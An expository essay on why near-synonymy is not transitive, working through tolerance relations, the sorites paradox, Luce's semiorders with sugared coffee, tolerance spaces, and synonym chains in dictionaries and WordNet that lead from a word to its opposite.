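# Why near-synonymy is not transitive: chains and stacks of small meaning-preserving edits

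## Near-synonyms, equivalence relations and the sorites paradox

Near-synonyms are expressions that mean nearly the same thing, like *mistake* and *error*. In many contexts, one can replace the other with little change in meaning. This relation is called approximate synonymy. Exact synonymy is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Approximate synonymy is not transitive, because A can be close in meaning to B, and B to C, without A being close in meaning to C.

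- The manager was unhappy with the report.
- The manager was annoyed with the report.
- The manager was angry about the report.
- The manager was furious about the report.

Someone passing on office news could replace any of these sentences with its neighbour without much complaint from the listener. But the first and last sentences give different news, since an unhappy manager may only want another draft.

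Such series are easy to build because few words match exactly in meaning. In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, Edmonds and Hirst (2002) call two words absolute synonyms only if either can replace the other wherever their shared meaning is intended, with no change in truth or effect, and they think such pairs are very rare. Sets of near-synonyms like *lie*, *falsehood*, *untruth* and *fib* are common. A lie is a deliberate deception, an untruth may come from ignorance, and a fib, which is a childish word, is deliberate but trivial. Other sets differ in attitude (*skinny*, *thin*, *slim*) or in formality (*drunk*, *inebriated*). Each replacement adds or removes some such shade of meaning, and these changes need not cancel out over several replacements.

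### Same and nearly the same

Three properties of relations let us state the problem exactly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which treats dictionaries as mathematical graphs, defines these properties in the standard way. A relation is reflexive if everything is related to itself, symmetric if y is related to x whenever x is related to y, and transitive if x is related to z whenever x is related to y and y is related to z. "Is the same height as" has all three properties, "is taller than" is only transitive, and "lives next door to" is symmetric but not transitive.

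An equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and it is useful because it sorts things into classes. The equivalence class of x contains everything to which x bears the relation. The classes never overlap and leave nothing out, so each person, for example, belongs to exactly one class of people of the same height.

Having the same height is transitive for a general reason. Barcelo explains in *Is synonymy transitive?*, a post on a philosophy blog, that if a relation holds between x and y just when F(x) = F(y), for some feature F such as length, colour or content, then the relation is transitive because identity is. Synonymy is still transitive if we define synonyms as expressions that can be swapped without changing the truth value of any sentence, since having the same truth value is another identity.

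If synonymy requires only similar rather than identical meanings, it is no longer guaranteed to be transitive. Barcelo suggests a version in fuzzy logic, where sentences are true to a degree between 0 and 1. Two expressions count as synonyms if swapping them always changes the degree of truth by less than some small amount d. Suppose that d is 0.15, and that three expressions make a certain sentence true to the degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and second differ by 0.1, as do the second and third, so each pair counts as synonyms if the difference also stays below 0.15 in every other sentence. The first and third differ by 0.2, so they are not synonyms.

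The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the same construction for any set of points with distances between them, in which the relation "closer than ε" is a tolerance, meaning a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. It is reflexive because every point is at distance zero from itself, and symmetric because x is as far from y as y is from x. It need not be transitive because two steps shorter than ε can cover almost 2ε, and n steps almost nε. If the points sat in tight clumps with wide gaps between them, the relation would be transitive. Transitivity fails where there are intermediate cases, and vocabulary has many of them.

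Researchers who sort words into classes for computers have a reason to define synonymy so that this problem doesn't arise. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022), for example, starts from the definition in WordNet, a lexical database of English, which counts two expressions as synonyms in a context if swapping them there does not change the truth value. It argues that this definition is too broad, because *person* can replace *woman* in a remark about a woman somebody met yesterday and the remark stays true. The paper instead counts two terms as synonyms if and only if they name the same concept, which makes synonymy an equivalence relation.

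*Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) treats absolute synonymy as transitive and near-synonymy as non-transitive. Near-synonymy requires only that two words be interchangeable in some contexts. The paper's example is the triple *accusation*, *charge*, *cost*. This example is a little too easy, because *charge* can mean an accusation in court or a price in a shop, and choosing either sense breaks one of the two links. In the sentences about the manager, no word switches between unrelated senses. Small differences in meaning add up, and distinguishing senses more carefully would not prevent this.

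Edmonds and Hirst define near-synonyms as words that link to the same coarse concept, with the finer differences stored beneath it. This relation is transitive, because linking to the same concept is another case of F(x) = F(y). Edmonds and Hirst remark that at an absurdly coarse grain any two words are synonyms, since every word denotes a thing, while at a fine enough grain perhaps no two are. A grain in between creates boundaries between clusters, and two words on either side of a boundary may be closer to each other than to some members of their own clusters. Transitivity therefore fails when readers judge near-synonymy pair by pair, by how close two meanings are.

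### Five words about a towel

Five words for the state of a towel, *damp*, *moist*, *wet*, *soaked* and *frayed*, can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two that could replace each other in a remark about the towel with little change in meaning. Suppose the only lines join *damp* to *moist*, *moist* to *wet* and *wet* to *soaked*, leaving *frayed* unconnected. Each word can replace itself, and the lines have no direction, so this is a tolerance relation. It is not an equivalence relation, because *damp* is joined to *moist* and *moist* to *wet*, but *damp* is not joined to *wet*.

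Getting equivalence classes from this relation requires adding or removing lines. The transitive closure adds a line between any two words already connected by a path, so here it links *damp* to *wet*, *moist* to *soaked* and *damp* to *soaked*. The result is an equivalence relation with two classes, one holding the four words for moisture and the other holding *frayed*, but it wrongly makes *damp* and *soaked* synonyms. Removing lines takes fewer changes, since deleting the one between *moist* and *wet* is enough. That leaves *damp* with *moist*, *wet* with *soaked*, and *frayed* by itself. But the deleted line was as well justified as the other two, and the new classes separate two words that had counted as near-synonyms.

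*Fighting with the Sparsity of Synonymy Dictionaries* (2017) reports a test of the first remedy on real data, which tried to fill gaps in a graph of Russian synonyms by linking words that several short paths already connected. Precision fell quickly as the rule was loosened, and the results were usable only when the rule allowed paths of length two and required at least five of them. The method found good pairs, such as the Russian verbs for "show up" and "appear", but it also paired "boss" with "tsar" and "solid" with "correct". The paper's explanation is that no word is a perfect synonym of another, so each extra word along a path is another chance to lose the synonymy.

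### The heap

All this is untidy but consistent, whereas the similar-looking sorites paradox ends in a contradiction. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap, and it is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The argument goes as follows.

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
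- If one grain does not make a heap, neither do two.
- If two grains do not make a heap, neither do three.
- The premises continue in this way up to the last: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, neither do a million.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each of the 999,999 "if" premises looks true, and the only rule of inference is that P and "if P then Q" together give Q, yet the conclusion is false. The same reasoning works in reverse. A million grains do make a heap, and removing them one at a time leads to the conclusion that a single grain is also a heap.

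A shorter version replaces the long list with the general premise that, for every number n, if n grains do not make a heap, then n + 1 grains do not. This premise rests on the tolerance principle, which holds that a vague word that applies to a thing also applies to anything that differs from it only slightly. The term goes back to the philosopher Crispin Wright, who wrote about the "tolerance" of vague words in the 1970s. It is easy to confuse with the mathematical term "tolerance relation", which is a relation between two things that are close to each other. The tolerance principle carries a verdict on one of those things ("is a heap", "is bald") over to the other.

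This difference determines whether there is a paradox. Let the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for the four sentences about the manager, and call two numbers near if they differ by at most 1. Then 1 is near 2, 2 is near 3, and 3 is near 4, but 1 is not near 4. These facts are all true in arithmetic, so a relation with this structure is consistent. A contradiction arises only if we add a further claim, such as that the verdict "reports mild displeasure" carries across every small step. The verdict fits the first sentence and not the last, so the added claim would imply that the last sentence both reports mild displeasure and does not.

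A sorites argument that uses the predicate "means nearly the same as the first sentence" assumes that near-synonymy is transitive. The predicate applies to the second sentence in the chain. Extending it to the third because the third is close to the second requires assuming that any near-synonym of a near-synonym of the first sentence is also a near-synonym of the first. Anyone who denies that near-synonymy is transitive has already rejected this assumption. The same pattern occurs without paradox among numbers. If "near" means differing by at most 1, then 2 is near 1 and 3 is near 2, but 3 is not near 1.

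This solution is less satisfying when each step is much smaller than the largest difference that "nearly" allows. *Nearly* is vague, and no tiny change seems enough to make it stop applying, just as no single grain seems enough to make a heap. Philosophers' replies include positing sharp boundaries that nobody can know, revising logic, and treating meanings as shifting with context.

### Chains of edits and stacks of edits

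The size of a step also depends on the observer and which states they compare. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) gives an example in which sand pours out at one grain per millisecond while an observer looks once a second, so a thousand grains arrive between looks. The observer may well see no heap at the first look and a heap at the second, without having to judge the effect of a single grain.

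With texts, too, the judgment depends on which version the judge compares against. In a chain of edits, the judge compares each version with the one just before it. The sentences about the manager form a chain, because whoever approves "The manager was angry about the report" compares it with the version containing *annoyed*, not the one containing *unhappy*. The change of meaning that builds up along the chain is called semantic drift.

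A stack of edits changes different parts of one text at once, and the judge compares each edit separately with the original. For example, a job reference might say, "She is a careful worker, frank with colleagues and firm about deadlines." An editor could replace *careful* with *cautious*, *frank* with *blunt*, and *firm* with *rigid*. With any one of these replacements, the reference is still favourable, though slightly less so. All three together give "She is a cautious worker, blunt with colleagues and rigid about deadlines", which few employers would read as praise.

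The judge approved three replacements one at a time, but combining them produces texts the judge never saw. With three places and one alternative at each, there are eight texts: the original, three with one replacement, three with two and one with all three. The judge has read only the first four. With ten such places there are 1,024 texts, and ten approvals leave 1,013 of them unread. Robustness guarantees for text classifiers often cover whole sets of this kind, known as perturbation sets.

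If differences of meaning behave like distances, a chain of n edits, each shorter than ε, ends less than nε from where it began. That bound may be large, but anyone can measure the actual drift by comparing the last version with the first. For a stack, approving each replacement separately shows that it stays within ε of the original by itself, but this doesn't limit how far the text containing all the replacements is from the original, because nobody has compared that text with anything.

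Making the replacements in order, *cautious* first, then *blunt*, then *rigid*, turns the stack into a chain, but the judge approved only the first step of that chain. The second step puts *blunt* into a sentence that already contains *cautious*, whereas the judge approved it in a sentence that still had *careful*. Carrying the approval over assumes that the size of an edit does not depend on the words around it. The job reference is a counterexample, since a reader who has met *cautious* is readier to hear *blunt* as a complaint. Even where the assumption holds, three steps shorter than ε can add up to almost 3ε, so a stack is subject to both the interaction between edits and the accumulation of small changes found in a chain.

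## Sweetened coffee and the smallest noticeable difference

Indifference, like near-synonymy, is not always transitive. A person is indifferent between two options if he prefers neither to the other. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, which makes it an equivalence relation and lets them draw indifference curves, lines joining options that a person ranks equally. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot perfectly distinguish options of nearly equal value.

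Luce's example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, starts with someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. If a cube weighs x grams, cup i contains (1 + i/100)x grams of sugar, so cup 0 has one cube, cup 400 has five, and each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Luce thinks it evident that the drinker will be indifferent between any cup and the next. But the drinker is not indifferent between the first cup and the last, since he prefers one cube to five.

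If a sugar cube weighs 4 grams, the row runs from 4 grams of sugar to 20 in steps of 0.04 grams. A waiter could replace the drinker's cup with the next one 400 times, and the drinker would never have a reason to object to an exchange, but he would end up with a drink he dislikes. The exchanges form a chain of edits.

Luce's row of cups is a thought experiment, and we can accept its premise without holding the tasting. *Measurement-Theoretic Foundation of Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes a passage in which Luce makes the same point about weights. If indifference were transitive, a person would be "unable to detect any weight differences, however great", because a series of additions too small to feel leads from any light object to any heavy one, and all the objects in the series would have to feel alike.

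### Preference with a threshold

The drinker cannot taste very small differences in sweetness. In psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, the just noticeable difference is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can recognise. Luce brought this idea into the theory of preference by defining a kind of ordering he called a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958) simplified his axioms in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*. Write xPy for "the drinker definitely prefers x to y". Then P is a semiorder if the following hold for all cups x, y, z and w.

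- xPx never holds.
- If xPy and zPw, then xPw or zPy.
- If zPx and xPy, then zPw or wPy.

Indifference between x and y means that neither xPy nor yPx holds.

The axioms are easier to grasp in numerical form. Each cup has a score u, and xPy holds exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y) + t, where t is a fixed threshold. For the coffee, let u be 20 minus the grams of sugar, so a sweeter cup scores lower, and let t be 1. Cup 0 scores 16, cup 25 scores 15 and cup 50 scores 14. The drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 25 because 16 is not greater than 15 + 1, and between cups 25 and 50 because 15 is not greater than 14 + 1. But he prefers cup 0 to cup 50 because 16 is greater than 14 + 1.

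Strict preference remains transitive. If u(x) > u(y) + t and u(y) > u(z) + t, then u(x) > u(z) + 2t, which is more than preference requires. Transitivity also follows from the axioms without any numbers. If zPx and xPy, then the third axiom with w = z implies that either zPz or zPy. The first axiom rules out zPz, so zPy.

The other two axioms also follow from the scores. For the third, if the drinker prefers z to x and x to y, then z and y are more than 2t apart, so no fourth cup can be within t of both. For the second, suppose that xPy and zPw but neither xPw nor zPy. Adding the two preferences gives u(x) + u(z) > u(y) + u(w) + 2t, but adding the two failures gives u(x) + u(z) ≤ u(y) + u(w) + 2t, a contradiction.

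So scores with a threshold always produce a semiorder. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. If a person's verdicts obey the three axioms, some scores reproduce them all, with xPy exactly when the score of x exceeds that of y by more than 1. We can find these scores from the pairwise verdicts alone, without knowing the grams of sugar.

In *Science and Hypothesis*, some decades before Luce, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described experiments in which people could not distinguish a weight A of 10 grams from a weight B of 11 grams, or B from a weight C of 12 grams, but easily distinguished A from C. He wrote the results as A = B, B = C, A < C, and considered this an intolerable conflict with the law of contradiction, since two things equal to a third must equal each other. He resolved it by supposing that A and B do differ but our senses are too coarse to detect the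 difference. He thought this conflict led people to invent the continuous number line.

The contradiction disappears if "=" means "feels the same as". The results are then also evidence that A and B differ, because C feels heavier than A but not heavier than B. Scott and Suppes use such indirect evidence to order things. They rank x at least as high as y if everything that feels heavier than x also feels heavier than y, and everything that feels lighter than y also feels lighter than x. This ranks C above B and B above A, though no one felt either difference directly. Scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, B and C reproduce all three results if one thing feels heavier than another only when its score is at least 1 higher.

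A fixed threshold can work even when the just noticeable difference in grams varies, if weights are scored on a suitable scale. People who notice an extra 2 grams on a 10-gram weight will not notice it on a kilogram, and Luce's theory lets the just noticeable difference vary with the level of utility. Fechner's law, which Poincaré mentions, makes sensation proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios of weight become equal differences of sensation. If a person notices any increase above 15 per cent, the score can be the logarithm of the weight and the threshold the logarithm of 1.15. The steps from 10 to 11 grams and from 11 to 12 fall below the threshold, and the step from 10 to 12 is above it.

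The sharp line between preference and indifference is an idealisation, though. People's answers near the threshold vary from trial to trial, so Fechner's approach was statistical. Suzuki notes that Luce offered the semiorder as a non-statistical counterpart.

### How far n small steps can go

The bound on a chain of small steps comes from adding the steps up. If each score in a chain of cups x₀, x₁, …, xₙ differs from the one before by less than t, the difference between the last score and the first is a sum of n such steps:

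u(xₙ) − u(x₀) = [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so the total is less than nt.

The bound also gives the smallest number of steps needed for a given change. The first and last cups in Luce's row differ by 16 grams, so if the threshold is 1 gram, a chain needs at least 17 steps to keep each one below it. Luce uses 400, which makes each step far too small to taste, so the drinker is clearly indifferent between neighboring cups.

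How close a chain comes to the bound depends on the direction of its steps as well as their size. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 400 times, adding 0.04 grams of sugar for each head and removing 0.04 grams for each tail. The typical distance from the starting amount is √400 × 0.04 = 0.8 grams, which the drinker would not notice. The same 400 steps in one direction add up to 16 grams. An editor who always picks the slightly harsher of two words will therefore move a text further from its original meaning than one who picks at random.

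The drinker reports indifference 400 times in both cases, so his reports don't distinguish them. With a threshold of 1 gram, those reports are compatible with any total change from zero to almost 400 grams.

If the cups also vary in strength or temperature, the bound still holds as long as their differences behave like distances. In particular, they must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. People's judgments of similarity do not always obey the rules of distance, so for meanings the triangle inequality is an assumption.

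### Tolerance spaces

Poincaré then asked what remains of a continuum if we know only which sensations a person can tell apart. Each sensation, he wrote, is surrounded by a kind of fog, because nobody can distinguish it from its immediate neighbours. He defined a physical continuum as a collection in which any two sensations are connected by a series of sensations, each indistinguishable from the one before it. Luce's row of cups meets this definition.

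The mathematician E. C. Zeeman gave the idea its modern form in 1962, while modelling visual perception. He used a tolerance space, which is a set together with a tolerance relation on it. According to *Tolerance spaces* (2012), a survey of the subject's origins, Zeeman did not mention Poincaré, though Poincaré's writings already contain the notion implicitly. *Tolerance Automata* (Arbib, 1967) gives the example of points in the visual field, where two points are related if the eye cannot tell them apart.

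A tolerance space has no scores and no threshold, so it can describe things that do not lie on one scale. It still has a kind of distance, which Arbib defines as the fewest steps from one thing to another. With a 1-gram threshold, cups 0 and 400 are 16 steps apart, because each step can cover at most 25 cups. If no chain connects two things, they lie in separate components.

Poincaré showed that such a space has a number of dimensions. He removes some elements, which he calls a cut, and checks whether a chain can still get from one part of the collection to another without passing through anything indistinguishable from the removed elements. In Luce's row, removing cup 200 is enough to separate the two ends. A chain from cup 0 to cup 400 moves at most 25 cups at a time, so it has to include a cup between 175 and 225, and the drinker cannot tell any of those from cup 200. The row therefore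 has one dimension. If the cups also differ in milk, removing a single cup no longer separates the ends, because a chain can go around it through cups with more milk, then more sugar, then less milk. Blocking every route takes a whole line of cups, so this collection has two dimensions. The test uses only the drinker's ability to tell cups apart.

### Sorting five cups

A shopkeeper who wants to label coffees by sweetness has to sort them into classes. Suppose there are five cups and the drinker again notices only differences of more than 1 gram.

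| Cup | Grams of sugar | Other cups that taste the same |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | B, C |
| B | 4.2 | A, C |
| C | 4.8 | A, B, D |
| D | 5.6 | C, E |
| E | 6.4 | D |

The transitive closure puts all five cups in one class, because a chain runs from A to E. That class contains five pairs that the drinker can tell apart, including A and E, which differ by 2.4 grams. On Luce's full row, the closure would put all 401 cups in one class, so coffee with one cube of sugar would have the same label as coffee with five.

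A finer equivalence relation avoids such errors. Scott and Suppes call two things perfect substitutes if they stand in the same relations to everything else. Cups A and B qualify, since each tastes the same as C and different from D and E. C does not belong with them, because it tastes the same as D. The classes are {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}. No class contains two cups that taste different, but the classes split four of the five pairs that taste the same. On Luce's row, this method gives every cup a class of its own. For example, cups 0 and 1 taste the same, but the drinker can tell cup 0 from cup 26 and cannot tell cup 1 from cup 26.

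It is possible to split fewer pairs. The philosopher Timothy Williamson met this problem in *Logics of Phenomenal Character*, a chapter of his book *Identity and Discrimination* (1990), when he asked what makes two experiences the same in character. Sameness of character has to be transitive, but matching, or being indiscriminable, is not. Williamson's answer uses a "maximal M-relation", which is roughly an equivalence relation that joins only things that match and cannot be enlarged without joining some that do not. He found that more than one relation can meet this condition.

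Exactly two groupings of the five cups separate every pair that the drinker can tell apart and have no classes that could be merged without breaking that rule. One has the classes {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the other has {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. The first puts C with A and B, and the second puts it with D, although C tastes the same as all three.

In *Closer*, the philosophers De Clercq and Horsten build on Williamson's work and ask which equivalence relation best approximates a non-transitive one, and what "best" should mean. If it means changing the fewest verdicts, {A, B, C} and {D, E} is best, since it separates only one pair of cups that taste the same, C and D, while the other maximal relation separates three. But a shopkeeper who gets complaints only when two cups with the same label taste different might have no reason to prefer either.

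The remaining method allows groups to overlap. It collects every group of cups that all taste the same as one another and to which no other cup can be added, which here gives {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {D, E}. Two cups taste the same exactly when some group contains both, so these groups preserve all the drinker's verdicts. But C and D each belong to two groups, so a single group no longer includes every cup that tastes the same as C or D.

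Rudolf Carnap used groups like these, which he called similarity circles, in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928). His method, quasi-analysis, was meant to derive qualities such as colours from only the similarity of whole experiences. Nelson Goodman objected that every pair in a group can be similar without all the members sharing a quality. A red woollen scarf resembles a red cotton hat in colour, the cotton hat resembles a blue woollen hat in being a hat, and the blue hat resembles the scarf in being woollen. The three form one group, but no single quality is common to all of them. This cannot happen with the five cups, because cups that all taste the same as one another differ by at most one gram of sugar. Goodman's objection applies only to things that can be similar in several respects, as words can.

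### From cups to words

Some vocabulary does nearly fall on a single scale. *Damp*, *moist*, *wet* and *soaked* are ordered roughly by how much water is present, and the four sentences about the manager are ordered roughly by displeasure. If readers accept a replacement whenever the difference in degree is small, the coffee model fits these cases well.

Some near-synonyms cannot be placed on a single scale like this. If a friend wrote you "a careful reply", you could also call it *cautious*, *thorough* or *tactful*, and each of these is close to *careful*. But no two of the three are close to each other, since a cautious reply may be short and evasive, a thorough one blunt, and a tactful one vague. Suppose the four words could be placed on a line, with near-synonyms at most t apart and all other pairs more than t apart. The other three words would all be within t of *careful*, and at least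 two of them would be on the same side of it. Those two would then be at most t apart even though they are not near-synonyms, so no choice of scores and threshold works.

This difficulty does not arise on a flat surface. If the three words sit around *careful* like the corners of an equilateral triangle around its centre, each 0.9t from it, they are about 1.56t from one another. The threshold model therefore still works for words if meanings have several dimensions, but it then needs a definition of those dimensions and a way to compare a difference in tact with a difference in caution. Without these, t is undefined, and so is the bound of nt. It is still possible to count steps through a tolerance space, but the count depends partly on how many words the language has between two meanings. In a language with more words for dampness, the equivalents of *damp* and *soaked* would be more steps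 apart.

Failing to notice a change is also different from not minding it. The coffee drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, but an employer who reads that somebody is a *cautious* worker can see that the word isn't *careful* and may decide that the difference is too slight to matter. That threshold depends on the reader's purpose, so a lawyer comparing two drafts of a contract will set it lower than somebody passing on office news. The judgments of several readers, or of one reader on two occasions, may therefore not fit a single semiorder, even for words that lie on a scale.

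Anyone can also mix a cup whose sweetness falls between two others, but few words fall between *careful* and *cautious* in meaning. Whole texts are closer to Luce's row of cups. Replacing one word changes a long text less than it changes a short sentence, and a text with many replaceable words has a great many intermediate versions, each one word away from the next.

Extending a tolerance from words to texts takes a further decision, however, and Arbib's paper contains two ways of making it. In the first, two strings of symbols are within tolerance if they have the same length and each symbol is within tolerance of its counterpart. If the symbols are words, the reference for the *careful*, *frank* and *firm* worker is one small step from the version with *cautious*, *blunt* and *rigid*. Because this rule doesn't limit the number of changes, even a long text with every word replaced by a near-synonym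 is one small step from the original. The second comes from an example in which two states of a computer are within tolerance only if they differ in the contents of a limited number of storage registers. Applied to texts, this rule would limit how many words change but not how much each changes in meaning, so it would count "She is a reliable worker" and "She is an unreliable worker" as close.

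## Dictionary chains from a word to its opposite

Dictionaries and thesauruses record which words their editors considered close in meaning, so anyone can follow the references from entry to entry. Dmitri Borgmann, a writer on wordplay, did this for his book *Beyond Language* (1967) and printed two chains that end at the opposite of their first word, one of which leads from *black* to *white*.

- black, dark, obscure, hidden, concealed, snug, comfortable, easy, simple, pure, white

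The other leads from *ugly* to *beautiful*.

- ugly, offensive, insulting, insolent, proud, lordly, stately, grand, gorgeous, beautiful

Each word is supposedly a synonym of its neighbours. Borgmann named no source beyond "dictionary investigation", so Eckler (1988), in *Websterian Synonym Chains*, checked the first chain against the Second and Third Editions of Merriam-Webster's large American dictionary. For each pair of neighbours, the table gives his result and a phrase in which either word would do.

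| Link | Phrase | Second Edition | Third Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| black – dark | a … night | yes | no |
| dark – obscure | a … corner of the cellar | yes | yes |
| obscure – hidden | the … meaning of a poem | yes | yes |
| hidden – concealed | a … door | yes | yes |
| concealed – snug | they lay … until the search was over | yes | no |
| snug – comfortable | a … little cottage | yes | yes |
| comfortable – easy | in … circumstances | no | yes |
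| easy – simple | the question was … | no | yes |
| simple – pure | … greed | no | yes |
| pure – white | as … as snow | yes | no |

Each edition lacks three of the ten links, but none is missing from both, so a reader with both books can get from *black* to *white*. Some of the links are weak. The Second Edition lists *dark* as a synonym under *black*, but does not list *black* under *dark*. It also lists the nouns *ease* and *comfort* as synonyms, but not the corresponding adjectives.

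The meaning changes gradually in the first part of the chain. A black place has no light, a dark one has little, something obscure is hard to make out, and something hidden or concealed is out of sight. The later steps depend on words with more than one sense. *Snug* can describe a fugitive in a good hiding place or a warm cottage, *easy* can mean free from worry or free from difficulty, *simple* can mean not difficult or not mixed with anything else, and *pure* can mean unmixed or spotless. Each of the ten replacements in the table is reasonable, but each is made in a different context.

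### There and back in one dictionary

Eckler wanted stricter rules, with each chain keeping to a single dictionary. Because some references run in only one direction, he also wanted a second chain leading from the opposite back to the first word. He tried this with the adjectives in the ninth edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary, which has two kinds of reference. Some entries end with a list of synonyms, and these references always run both ways, so if the list under *clever* includes *cunning*, the list under *cunning* includes *clever*. Other references appear among the numbered definitions, where a single word can serve as a definition. Most of these run one way, probably because editors can define a rarer sense of a word with a plainer word and don't need to do the reverse.

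Below, → marks a one-way reference and ↔ marks a two-way reference. Eckler's route from *good* to *bad* passes through *acute*, and this is its first part:

- good ↔ clever ↔ cunning ↔ sly ↔ furtive ↔ secret → ticklish → critical → acute

From there it continues through harsher words.

- acute ↔ sharp → harsh ↔ rough → indelicate ↔ indecorous ↔ improper → incorrect → wrong → sinful → wicked ↔ evil ↔ bad

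The route back is shorter.

- bad → poor → mean → penurious ↔ stingy ↔ close → secret ↔ furtive ↔ sly ↔ cunning ↔ clever ↔ good

The chain from *good* to *bad* has 20 steps, and the chain from *bad* to *good* has 11. Eckler built similar pairs of chains for *true* and *false* and for *light* and *dark*.

A relation with one-way links is not symmetric, so it is not even a tolerance relation. The two-way links do form one if we also relate every word to itself, but Eckler left open whether two-way links alone can join a word to its opposite. Of his six chains, this one comes closest:

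- dark ↔ obscure ↔ vague → vacant ↔ empty → foolish ↔ simple ↔ easy ↔ light

Only two of its eight links run one way. Eckler also left open whether his chains were the shortest possible, and suggested using a computer to settle both questions.

Ron Hardin, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, had already used a computer to build several thousand chains from *The New Collins Thesaurus*, according to A. K. Dewdney's August 1987 column in Scientific American, which Eckler cites. The ten examples in the column had four to seven steps, but the great majority of the others reportedly had no more than three. Eckler's explanation for the short chains was that the thesaurus lists looser synonyms than the Webster dictionaries. The length of a chain therefore depends on the editors as well as on the language.

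### Switches of sense and gradual drift

One of the two ways a chain of synonyms changes meaning is by switching senses at an ambiguous word. In Brian Hayes's *The Web of Words* (American Scientist, 1999), *light* is an approximate synonym of both *weightless* and *pale*, which are not synonyms of each other.

The other way is gradual drift, as in the stretch from *clever* to *furtive* in Eckler's chain. A clever dealer is quick and skilful, a cunning dealer uses that skill to trick people, a sly dealer tricks them behind their backs, and a furtive dealer has something to hide but may have no skill. Each replacement changes the meaning only a little, but together the three turn a compliment into an accusation, without any word having to switch between unrelated senses.

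The difference matters for the bound from the coffee example, where a chain of n steps, each smaller than t, ends less than nt from its start. That bound needs the triangle inequality. Suppose we place every sense of every word as a point on a map of meanings and take the distance between two words to be the distance between their closest senses. Then *weightless* is very close to *light*, and *light* is very close to *pale*, but *weightless* is far from *pale*. This violates the triangle inequality, so the bound can fail. If a chain keeps to one sense of each word, its steps are distances between points and the bound holds, provided that differences of meaning behave like distances.

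WordNet prevents a chain from switching between senses of a word because its synonym sets, or synsets, contain senses of words. In 1999, WordNet had 26 senses of *light* as an adjective alone. The sense that goes with *weightless* is in one synset and the sense that goes with *pale* is in another, so a chain cannot arrive at *light* by the first and leave by the second. Because each sense belongs to exactly one synset, being in the same synset is an equivalence relation, and no chain of synonymous senses can leave the synset it starts in.

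These sets also stop gradual drift, but their compilers have to put a boundary somewhere along a gradual series. Hayes notes that many adjectives fall on a scale between two opposites, with *tepid* midway between *hot* and *cold*, and *warm* and *cool* closer to the middle than to the extremes. Words related to *angry* range in intensity from *annoyed* to *furious*, like the sentences about the manager. Dividing such a scale into synonym sets raises the same problem the shopkeeper had with the five cups.

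Words in the same synset can also differ in attitude. In *Sentiment and near-synonymy*, Gardiner notes that databases such as WordNet tend to group near-synonyms together, even though one may be positive about its subject and another negative. *Natural Language Processing Methods for Attitudinal Near Synonymy* gives the example of *stingy* and *frugal*, which both describe someone who spends little, though only *frugal* would suit a eulogy. Sense-based sets therefore almost completely prevent chains from switching between senses of a word, and limit drift between near-synonyms to the differences within a set.

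### From good to bad in four steps

Chains reappear in WordNet if we ignore the separate senses and link any two words that share a synset. In 2002, Kamps and Marx, in *Words with Attitude*, did this with WordNet's adjectives, hoping to measure how positive a word is by counting the steps from it to *good*. The measure started well, since *proper* is two steps away, through *right*, and *neat* is three. But *bad* is only four steps from *good*:

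- good, sound, heavy, big, bad

Each link makes sense in some phrase. Good advice is sound advice, sound sleep is heavy sleep, a woman heavy with child is big with child, and a bad storm is a big one. The meaning changes along the path because *sound*, *heavy* and *big* each switch senses. Kamps and Marx say the path is not due to an error in WordNet, which contains several other paths of the same length. They attribute it partly to how many senses the two end words have, 25 for *good* and 14 for *bad*.

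*Noble* is also four steps from *good*, so by this count it is no closer to *good* than *bad* is. The number of steps is a valid distance and obeys the triangle inequality, because joining a path from x to y with a path from y to z always gives a path from x to z. But it measures distance through a list of words, and a step through *heavy* can change the meaning far more than a step from *right* to *proper*.

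Kamps and Marx found a use for it anyway by comparing two distances. Their score for a word subtracts its distance to *good* from its distance to *bad*, then divides by four, the distance between *good* and *bad*. *Proper* is six steps from *bad* and two from *good*, so it scores (6 − 2)/4 = 1, the maximum. *Neat* is three steps from both and scores 0, and *noble* scores (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives* (Kamps, Marx and colleagues, 2004) compared these scores with a list of words that human judges had marked as positive or negative. The two agreed on 68 per cent of the 349 adjectives they had in common, and on 77 per cent of those left after excluding words with scores from −0.25 to 0.25. Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent, so the links contain some information about meaning, but not much for any single word.

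Other opposites are further apart in WordNet. *Strong* is six steps from *weak*, and *active* is 12 from *passive*. All six words belong to a connected group of 5,410 adjectives, a quarter of the adjectives in that version of WordNet. Kamps and colleagues found a similar group among the nouns and another among the verbs. The verb group holds 57 per cent of the verbs, and the next largest has 14 members. Adverbs have no such giant group. In the other three parts of speech, most of the remaining groups are tiny, with few of intermediate size.

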